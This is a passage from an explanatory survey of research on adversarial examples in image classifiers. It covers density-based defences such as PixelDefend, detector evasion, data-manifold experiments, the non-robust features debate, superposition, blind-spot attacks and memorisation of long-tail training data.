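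Their control experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. They randomly changed every colour value by up to 8 in either direction. Of 10,000 noisy images, 9,874 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the unmodified test images. The noisy images were therefore also very improbable, but the network still labelled 87.3% of them correctly.

Song and colleagues attributed this to the network's inductive bias, meaning the built-in tendencies that determine how a model treats inputs unlike its training data. To show that the data don't guarantee such behaviour, they described a classifier that uses the network's answer for images below 4.5 bits and guesses at random for the rest. Its standard accuracy would be about 90.6%, but it would classify only 11.0% of the noisy images correctly. A classifier can therefore have high standard accuracy and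 still fail on improbable inputs, but this doesn't explain why real networks handle improbable noise well and improbable attacks badly.

PixelDefend, the defence, tries to undo an attack by moving the image back towards probable ones. It goes through the colour values in order and replaces each with the most probable value within 16 of the one it received. The unmodified network then classifies the result. An adaptive version leaves an image alone if the PixelCNN already rates it as probable enough. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8:

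| Network | Unmodified images | Random noise | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92% | 87% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, iterative attack | 87% | 87% | 32% |
| Ordinary training with PixelDefend | 85% | 83% | 46% |
| Adversarial training on one-step attacks, with adaptive PixelDefend | 90% | 87% | 70% |

Song and colleagues doubted that an attacker could defeat the whole system, because gradients vanish in the long chain of replacement steps and their own attack on the combined system took about ten hours for 100 images and failed. Uesato and colleagues later broke the defence with a gradient-free attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) also broke it, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by running the replacement steps as usual but substituting a simple approximation when computing gradients. At a budget of 8, their attack cut the accuracy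 of an ordinarily trained network with PixelDefend to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

These attacks succeed on images that PixelDefend has already made more probable. If low probability were the only cause of the errors, PixelDefend should have corrected most of them. The test is inconclusive, though, because the replacement procedure is only approximate and leaves the images less probable than unmodified ones.

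### Detectors and how attackers evade them

If adversarial images reliably had low density, a density estimate could also detect them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. PixelDefend, which came out later that year, was not among the ten. Six of the detectors were much less effective than researchers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Against an attacker who did know, five added no robustness.

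One detector estimates density in the network's last hidden layer, which represents each image as a list of numbers used to choose the label. It gives an image a high score if its list is close to those of many training images in the predicted class. On MNIST it caught standard attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it could not work, because the adversarial image scored higher than the original 80% of the time. To evade the detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack for any score lower than the median training image's. This raised the average size of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81 in the ℓ₂ norm, at which point people can begin to notice it.

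Another detector looks for changes along directions in which natural images hardly vary, where boundary tilting would produce them. Adversarial MNIST digits did differ from natural ones in these directions, but only because the border pixels of MNIST images are almost always black and attacks turn some of them slightly grey. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

They also tried a statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. It failed to distinguish adversarial CIFAR-10 images from natural ones, even with 10,000 images. The test is approximate, and failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

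A PixelCNN assigns adversarial images lower probability than natural ones, while the hidden-layer detector often scores them as more typical. These results can both be correct because the PixelCNN measures density over pixels and the detector measures it over hidden-layer activations. The attack has pushed the image's hidden representation towards those of the wrong class, so the detector scores the image as a good example of that class.

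### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that the dependence on coordinates is a problem even for someone who knows the true density exactly. Suppose that a reversible function f re-encodes every input x without losing any information. The density in the new coordinates is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |J(x)|,

where J(x), the Jacobian determinant, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching a region lowers its density, and compressing it raises the density.

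A brightness value x that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has the same density everywhere in that range. If x² is stored instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 10 for a dark pixel with x = 0.05 and about 0.53 for a bright one with x = 0.95. The dark pixel now has 19 times the density of the bright one, although the scene hasn't changed. Le Lan and Dinh show that under mild conditions some reversible re-encoding makes the density the same for all inputs. Another can give each point any chosen density, and even reverse the original ranking.

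Changing how inputs are encoded does not change the probability of a region, because the same inputs still fall into it. It therefore makes sense to say that a network's errors together have a small probability, but whether an error lies at a point of low density depends on the coordinates. The PixelCNN avoids part of this problem because it assigns probabilities to exact images on a grid of 256 brightness levels. Renaming the images would not change those probabilities, but spacing the levels differently would.

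### High density without high probability

Density estimates can also mislead in pixel coordinates. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that calculates exact densities, on CIFAR-10 and then scored images of house numbers from SVHN. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean higher density. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference amounts to about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

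PixelCNNs, the type of model that PixelDefend uses, did the same, as did variational autoencoders, which learn a compressed code for each image. A Glow model trained on clothing pictures also gave higher densities to handwritten digits, but one trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the difference to the location and variance of each set of images and the shape of the model's density. If a density model can rate pictures from another dataset as more probable than its own test images, its low rating of an adversarial image is weak evidence that the image is unlike natural ones.

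*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), by much the same group, suggested an explanation that is easiest to see for a Gaussian distribution. The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at the centre, but in high dimensions samples almost never fall there, because there is so much more volume farther out. The log density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre, so with 3,072 dimensions it is about 1,536 higher at the centre than at a typical sample. That difference is about 39 times the standard deviation of the log density among samples. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) uses the same example to show that the densest region need not contain the typical inputs.

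If the centre of the Gaussian is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but the samples never look like it. Similarly, a model trained on clothing pictures gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, although nobody had observed the model producing one. The 2019 paper therefore proposed flagging inputs whose density is unusually low or unusually high compared with typical samples. This caught several of the cases in which a model had given another dataset higher density than its own, but the results varied greatly between models.

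PixelDefend's test flags only inputs with unusually low probability, so it would miss adversarial examples with typical density, such as those in the Gaussian example of a classifier with a 1% error rate. The test probably responds to the fine, noise-like pattern that attacks add, since random noise of the same size also triggers it.

### On and off the data manifold

Measuring an image's distance from the data manifold does not require a density estimate, but it does require knowing where the manifold is. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Every possible image corresponds to a letter, a font and a few numbers describing the transformation. They repeated their experiments on handwritten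 characters (EMNIST), clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) and portraits (CelebA), where they had to approximate the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues attacked test images with PGD and a budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range. They then searched for the image closest to each adversarial example that the generating process could have produced with the same letter and font. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly perpendicular to the manifold. For the handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold around each image by its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result. Since the letter-generating process can never produce such images, they describe their probability as zero, a stronger claim than PixelDefend's claim of low probability.

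To look for errors on the manifold, they changed the variables that generate an image instead of its pixels. For the letters, the attack searched for a slightly different shift, scale or rotation that made the network fail. For the other datasets, they trained a generative model for each class and changed the model's latent code, which keeps the image within its class. They found errors on the manifold, but these were much harder to find and looked quite different from the usual adversarial noise. In one case the attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and in another the collar of a pullover. Athalye and colleagues likewise found misclassified MNIST digits among images that a generative model could produce. The errors in the spheres experiment were also on the manifold.

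Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five networks at each size, and compared both kinds of error with ordinary test error. As the training set grew and test error fell, attacks along the manifold succeeded less often. The success rate of these attacks was closely related to test error for the letters and handwritten characters, and less closely for clothing, where the generative models were less accurate. Stutz and colleagues concluded that errors on the manifold are generalisation errors found by a search. Training on these errors lowered test error, especially with few training images.

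Attacks on the pixels succeeded about as often regardless of test error, unless the network had received adversarial training. A success rate can hide gradual improvement if the attack nearly always works, but the average size of the perturbation on the portraits supported the same conclusion. With ordinary training, a network that generalises better isn't automatically more robust, because more natural images provide little information about inputs off the manifold. Adversarial training does cover those inputs, and networks trained this way became more robust with more data. On the letters, they needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinarily trained networks to reach the same standard accuracy.

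On this evidence, robustness and generalisation are one problem for errors on the manifold, which more natural data would reduce, but not for the usual pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues also argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict, since in the Tsipras toy distribution the attacker can change an input's true label. Their evidence comes from small, simple images and does not include CIFAR-10. It supports the low-density explanation's account of where adversarial examples lie, but counts against the idea that collecting more of the same data would remove them.

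### Learning from mislabelled adversarial images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer the strongest rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. For a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Non-robust features, like the weak ones in the Tsipras toy distribution, are useful but not robustly useful.

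Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features by building a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. Take a training image, such as a picture of a dog.
2. Choose a target class t, such as "cat".
3. Change the image slightly, with an adversarial perturbation, until an ordinarily trained network classifies it as t.
4. Store the changed image with the label t.

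To a person, the resulting dataset looks like a collection of wrongly labelled pictures. In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class at random, so what a picture visibly showed did not help to predict its label. In the other, they assigned targets by a fixed rule, so all dogs might be labelled "cat" and all cats "ship". They then trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified images with correct labels.

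| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more surprising, because a network that had learned only from the pictures' visible content would label every test dog "cat" and score zero. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for natural images.

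This is hard to explain if the errors come from a lack of data. If the original network answered "cat" on perturbed dogs because it had never seen such inputs and its boundary there was arbitrary, the perturbation would carry no information about real cats. A second network could still learn to associate it with the label, but that would not help it recognise unmodified cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbation adds faint patterns that real cats have. These patterns are part of the data distribution, and the first network learned them from well-sampled images.

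Suppose that one such pattern averages +0.01 in cats and −0.01 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.002. It separates the classes almost perfectly, but a change of 0.02 gives a typical dog image the value of a typical cat image. In Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, by contrast, the directions in which images hardly vary carry almost no information about the class. The altered dog image may still lie in a low-density region, because a dog's shape rarely occurs together with a cat's faint pattern, although each is common by itself. The experiment therefore challenges only the explanation of why the network misclassifies adversarial examples, and does not determine whether they lie in low-density regions.

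Another experiment removed non-robust features instead. Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as a chosen training image. A network given ordinary training on these images had good standard accuracy and some robustness. When they used an ordinary network to adjust the images, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

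Ilyas and colleagues tested whether shared non-robust features explain transfer by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images. Adversarial examples made for the original network more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images.

### Replies to the features explanation

The perturbations might also contain weak traces of visible features, which would help a network in the random-target version. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that these traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of the 88% that a network reached. The fixed-rule version is less open to this objection, because the visible features of the original class are much stronger than any such traces and point to the wrong answer.

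In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. Training on them did not produce a good classifier, so they exploit quirks of one network and not patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that adversarial vulnerability can have other causes. They claim that models will remain vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and nothing discourages models from using them.

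In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the non-robust features are useful beyond ordinary classification. They used the pixel-adjustment method to make images that contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on these images with labels and with methods that need none. Contrastive learning, for example, teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, and diffusion models learn to restore noisy images. They put a simple linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much the network had learned. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as a share of the accuracy after training on natural images.

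| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Diffusion model | 86.1% | 14.1% |
| Contrastive learning | 77.5% | 7.4% |

On CIFAR-10, non-robust features kept 30.7% of the natural accuracy under the least favourable method, compared with 79.1% for robust features. Adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to a training method, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images to trigger a particular label.

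The comparison goes too far in one respect, because a planted pattern does not occur in clean test images. Ilyas and colleagues' networks classified clean test images correctly using what they had learned from perturbations, so the patterns they learned do predict labels in natural data, even if few training methods use them. Li and colleagues also extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which may favour supervised learning. They also found, more damagingly, that networks trained on the supposedly robust images had only limited robustness under AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ norm, and hardly any when they had learned without labels. Filtering the data is therefore not enough to make a network reliably robust.

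### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A layer with n units can hold at most n features in directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more than n by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Networks can learn to ignore small activations, which is usually enough to handle this interference on ordinary inputs.

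An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Activating one of them at strength 0.2 adds 0.02 to the target, but activating all 50 at that strength adds 1. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, except that the interference can add up again at each layer.

Gorton and Lewis studied superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from 10% to 100% of the time. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In the comparison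 they illustrate, features interfered with one another about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

This mechanism is consistent with part of the low-density explanation. Many interfering features rarely occur together, so their interference adds little to the average loss and ordinary training does little to remove it. The attacked input is an improbable combination of features, but the network fails on it because it has too few units to represent the features separately, and more examples of each feature would not change that. Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to explain the relabelling experiment. They argue that the perturbations activate combinations of useful features, so a network trained on the perturbed images learns something that works on clean images.

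The evidence from full-sized networks is weaker. Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity down into a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, as would be expected if robust networks have less superposition. They could not change the amount of superposition in these networks to see whether robustness changed, so the claim that superposition causes poor robustness remains untested in real image classifiers.

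## Measurements of natural inputs far from the training data

The low-density explanation also predicts that unaltered photographs with few similar images in the training sample are easier to attack than common ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this on adversarially trained networks in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss only in small balls around the training images, so they expected it to protect test images less if they were far from every training image.

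### Distance to the nearest training images

Pixel distance is a poor guide to how alike two photographs are, because a slight movement of the camera changes nearly every value. The researchers instead compared images by their activations in a hidden layer of a network. For each test image x, they found the five training images x₁ to x₅ with the closest activations and averaged the distances:

D(x) = (‖h(x) − h(x₁)‖₂ + … + ‖h(x) − h(x₅)‖₂) / 5,

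where h(x) is the list of activations for x. A large D means that the training sample is sparse around x, at least as the network represents it. A density estimate based on the same activations worked poorly, because each image has hundreds or thousands of them.

They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to attack test images that the network labelled correctly, and grouped the images by D. Attacks tended to succeed more often at larger D on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 the result was similar with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours. It was also similar whether the activations came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one.

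The low-density explanation predicts this, but distance in a hidden layer also reflects how hard an image is to classify. A blurred cat that looks somewhat like a dog will be some way from typical cats and close to the decision boundary, so it will be easy to attack however many cats the training set contains. Leaving out misclassified images removes the worst of these cases, but the study does not separate rare images from ambiguous ones.

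Zhang and colleagues also compared whole datasets, using the average distance and an estimate of the K-L divergence between training and test images. This divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ.

| Dataset | Attack budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Average distance, normalised | K-L divergence | Attack success | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
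| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.046 | 6.4% | 86.1% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.119 | 9.7% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.67 | 0.571 | 37.9% | 87.0% |

CIFAR-10 test images are the farthest from their training data and the easiest to attack, even though the attacker has the smallest budget. The success rate for CIFAR-10 is probably too low, since the 20-step PGD attack on Mądry and colleagues' network succeeded on about 48% of the images the network had classified correctly.

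The other two datasets are harder to compare. MNIST digits are slightly closer to their training data than the clothing pictures are to theirs, yet they are easier to attack, but the attacker's budget for MNIST is also three times larger. The divergence puts all three datasets in the expected order, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a rough measure. The CIFAR-10 figure falls from 0.571 to 0.143 when the activations come from an ordinarily trained network. The datasets also differ in colour, content and budget, so they are weak evidence for any single cause.

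### Changing the contrast of test images

Zhang and colleagues define a "blind spot" as a natural input far from the training examples that the network labels correctly but that is vulnerable to adversarial attack. They say that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are in blind spots, but they infer this from the success of attacks, so the figure is not evidence that sparse data causes the failures. Their rescaling experiment is a better test because it creates the unusual inputs before attacking them.

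With pixel values running from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white), they replaced each test image x with

x′ = αx + β.

A value of α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive β brightens the whole image. People can still read the digits easily. The researchers tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model, which had not been trained on digits altered in this way. Because lower contrast makes a given perturbation relatively larger, they also counted successful attacks within a stricter perturbation limit of 0.3α.

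| α | β | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but most of the robustness disappeared. On Fashion-MNIST, cutting contrast by 10% and slightly brightening the images raised attack success from 6.4% to 62.6%. Certified defences, which train a network so that a mathematical proof can rule out any successful perturbation of a given image within a set budget, had the same weakness. With a budget of 0.1, attacks on one of these defences succeeded on 2.15% of ordinary MNIST digits and 86.35% of rescaled ones.

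Zhang and colleagues conclude that rescaling moves digits into low-density regions, but with α = 0.7 and β = 0, the distribution of their distance measure D was so close to the original that they could not reliably detect the change. The low density is therefore an inference, which is reasonable in pixel coordinates because MNIST digits have black backgrounds and the rescaled ones have grey backgrounds. In the hidden layer, the rescaled digits look about as typical as the originals, so Le Lan and Dinh's point that density depends on the coordinates applies here too.

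The success rates also suggest, more specifically, that the network fails because it learned to ignore background values only up to roughly the highest level used in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker in training could brighten a black background pixel to 0.30 at most. A rescaled digit starts with a lighter background, so the same budget can brighten the pixel further. With α = 0.9, β = 0 and a budget of 0.3, for example, the pixel can reach 0.35. The success rates in the table rise with this maximum, from 9.7% at 0.30 to 15.2% at 0.32, 52.3% at 0.34, 75.2% at 0.35, about 82% at 0.36 and 0.37, about 94% at 0.40, and over 98% from 0.45 upwards.

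On this reading, a blind-spot attack resembles an ordinary attack with a larger budget, part of which is used to change the contrast. Zhang and colleagues accept that their attack goes beyond what adversarial training is meant to withstand. The experiment does show a gap in what the training covered, but that gap concerns background brightness and has little to do with how many similar digits the sample contains.

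### Retraining on altered images

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered the training images as well as the test images. In one experiment they lowered the contrast of MNIST digits with the same formula, using α = 0.932 and β = 0. A network adversarially trained on these digits had 94.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3, compared with 95.1% for the original digits. The modest loss of contrast therefore did not make the digits noticeably harder to defend, and the network in the blind-spot experiment probably failed because its training had not included such digits.

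Other harmless changes do affect robustness even after retraining. Ding and colleagues changed the saturation of CIFAR-10 images and trained a new network at each saturation level p. Raising p above 2 pushes every colour value towards 0 or 1, lowering it below 2 moves the colours towards mid-grey, and p = 2 leaves the image unchanged.

| Saturation level p | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
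|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

From p = 1 to p = 16, the accuracy of ordinary training varied by about 2 percentage points and robust accuracy by 46. Smoothing the edges of MNIST digits had the opposite effect, lowering robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1% while leaving the accuracy of ordinary training at about 99%. Making CIFAR-10 images lighter or darker, as a different camera exposure would, also changed robust accuracy considerably.

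A theoretical example shows how this can happen without any change in density. Suppose inputs fill a cube evenly and the label depends on whether the first coordinate is above one half. An attacker with budget ε can fool the best possible classifier only on inputs whose first coordinate is within ε of one half, a share of 2ε. Now suppose the inputs are rearranged, without losing information, so that the label depends on whether the average of all coordinates is above one half. The density is still the same everywhere and a perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker can move the average by ε, and with many coordinates nearly every input's average is within ε of one half. With 3,072 coordinates and the usual CIFAR-10 budget, about 6% of inputs are vulnerable in the first case and at least 91% in the second.

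Ding and colleagues did not find the cause of the effect in real images. Saturated images are closer to the limits of the brightness range, which leaves less room for perturbations, but letting the attacker go outside the range made almost no difference. Saturation also increases the distance between classes, and this distance correlates with robustness, but smoothed digits were less robust than rescaled ones whose classes were equally far apart.

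These results fit poorly with a simple version of the low-density explanation. Saturation makes the training images sparser in pixel space, yet robust accuracy rises. The number of examples still matters, since robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 variants was still increasing at the full training set size. On the MNIST variants, it stopped improving at 27,000 images.

### Why fitting rare examples improves average accuracy

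The case that scarce data causes errors is much stronger for unperturbed inputs. Feldman's long-tail theory explains why fitting even strange training examples can lower the average error. A learner often cannot label a rare subpopulation correctly until it has seen a member, and some subpopulations will have exactly one member in the training set. Fitting that example may be the only way to label the subpopulation's other members correctly.

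With 1,000 training inputs, Feldman's example has 500 uncommon groups, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 500,000 extremely rare groups, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Each kind of group accounts for half of all inputs. A coin toss decides which of two labels each group gets, so the learner can only guess the label of a group it has not seen.

About 684 groups will appear exactly once in the training set, of which about 184 are uncommon and 500 extremely rare. Each uncommon group holds 0.1% of all inputs, and guessing would get half of them wrong, so fitting its one example lowers the error rate by 0.05 percentage points. Fitting all 184 lowers it by 9.2 points, while fitting the 500 extremely rare examples lowers it by only 0.025 points. But the learner can't tell from one example how common the group is, so it has to fit all 684 to get the benefit. Its error rate is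 about 34.2% if it fits them all and about 43.4% if it ignores them.

Feldman proves that when a learner gets wrong a training example that is the only one from its group, the expected error rises by at least the average probability of such groups, which is about 0.00027 here. In many real datasets, the frequencies of subpopulations fall off slowly. If a group's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, and there are 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. With ten equally common classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. If no groups have a probability near 1/n, where n is the size of the training set, fitting single examples barely reduces the error.

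The theory assumes that fitting one example also changes the learner's answer on the rest of its group. Feldman shows that this holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers when the groups form tight clusters, and for some linear classifiers in very high dimensions, and expects it to hold for deep networks. The theory also explains why networks fit mislabelled examples, since the given label is still the best available guess when an example has nothing similar around it.

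*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) analyses a classifier that cannot fit a rare group of inputs. The motivating example is film reviews, where a few negative reviews are full of positive phrases ("tremendous promise") before the verdict. In the model, positive reviews cluster around a point μ, most negative ones around −μ, and a share 1 − p of the negative ones around 3μ, on the far side of the positive cluster. A standard linear classifier has an error rate of about (1 − p)/2 no matter how far apart the clusters are. With p = 0.9, it is right about 95% of the time but nearly always wrong on the unusual negative reviews. A classifier that can give these reviews their own cluster has an error rate close to zero.

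An example can be rare even if it belongs to a large group. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines the tail by how far an example departs from the features its class shares. An oddly written 3 is in the tail because of its shape, however many 3s the dataset contains.

### The memorisation score

To test the theory, researchers need to know which examples a network fits only because it trained on them. Feldman defines the memorisation score of training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, as

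mem(i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i],

where S is the training set, h is the resulting network and the probabilities reflect the random choices made in training. The score is close to 0 if the other examples are enough to predict the label. It is close to 1 if the network gets the example right only after training on it.

Computing this directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). Each network was trained on a random 70% of the training set, so for any example they could compare the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

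About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, and about 36% of CIFAR-100 training images had a score of at least 0.25. MNIST had far fewer high scores, as the theory predicts for a dataset with little variety and many examples per class. Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with high scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, although many were ambiguous or mislabelled.

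A stronger test is to look for single training images that change the network's prediction on individual test images. Feldman and Zhang defined the influence of a training image on a test image like memorisation, but as the change in accuracy on the test image rather than on the training image itself. They then searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the influence was at least 0.15 and the training image's memorisation score was at least 0.25.

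| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images that depend on one training image only | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the pairs look alike to a person. Removing the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. So this small number of rare training examples improved accuracy almost entirely on a few similar test images.

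Part of this effect comes from how the data was collected. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 are nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs fall below 0.4, so duplicates do not explain the whole result. Useful rare examples and mislabelled ones can both have high scores. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) ranks examples by five other measures of how well the dataset represents them, and uses disagreements between the rankings to find memorised exceptions and uncommon subgroups.

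As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its hidden layers, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The hidden layers had already placed the memorised images close to others of their class. In the blind-spot study, Zhang and colleagues measured distance in such layers, so an image that looks unusual to a person may not be unusual by their measure.

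### A correct label without a robust neighbourhood

Feldman and Zhang measured accuracy only on unperturbed images. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, one training example was enough for accuracy but not for robustness, and the same can happen with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. If a test input is at distance a from the closest training example of its own class and at distance b from the closest example of any other class, the classifier is right when a is less than b. A perturbation of size ε can increase a by ε and reduce b by ε, so the label is certain to stay the same only if b − a is greater than 2ε. If a is 9 and b is 10, the label is correct, but only perturbations smaller than 0.5 are certain to be harmless. If more examples from the same group reduce a to 4, this limit rises to 3,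 although the label was already correct.

One example therefore improves standard accuracy by making a smaller than b, while robustness depends on how much smaller a is. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses a similar argument to prove that enough examples always produce a robust classifier if one exists, but the number required grows exponentially with the dimension. In the blind-spot experiment, the network labelled low-contrast digits correctly without training on any, so a network can be accurate on an unusual kind of input without having seen examples of it.

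The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) concludes that memorising atypical examples improves generalisation in trained networks but undermines their adversarial robustness. It distinguishes atypical examples from noisy ones and rare classes, because training methods that treat all three alike may discard useful examples along with harmful ones.

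Adversarial training may depend more on memorisation than ordinary training does. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that hard examples become more difficult to learn as the perturbation budget grows, and that adversarially trained networks learn them mainly by memorising them. A network that has only memorised how to resist attacks on one image may have learned little that helps it with the next image of the same kind. Hard examples are not always rare, however, since a blurred picture of a common animal can also be hard.

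## Training experiments that give vulnerable or rare points more weight

Measurements on a trained network can identify which inputs are easy to attack, but not whether the network fails on them because training gave them too little weight. To test this, researchers train new networks with more weight on chosen examples.

Computer vision researchers already used a procedure of this kind, called hard-negative mining, and Szegedy and colleagues compared their search for adversarial examples to it. Developers find training examples whose correct label the current model gives a low probability, then give them more emphasis in the training distribution and train again. Developers also often trained on randomly deformed copies of each image, but such copies resemble one another and come from the same distribution throughout training, whereas a search for errors adapts to what the model currently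 gets wrong.

Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a small MNIST network by mixing a pool of adversarial examples into the training set and constantly replacing some of them with new ones. The network's test error on unperturbed images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of this size trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 1.3% with dropout. They saw this improvement only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers.

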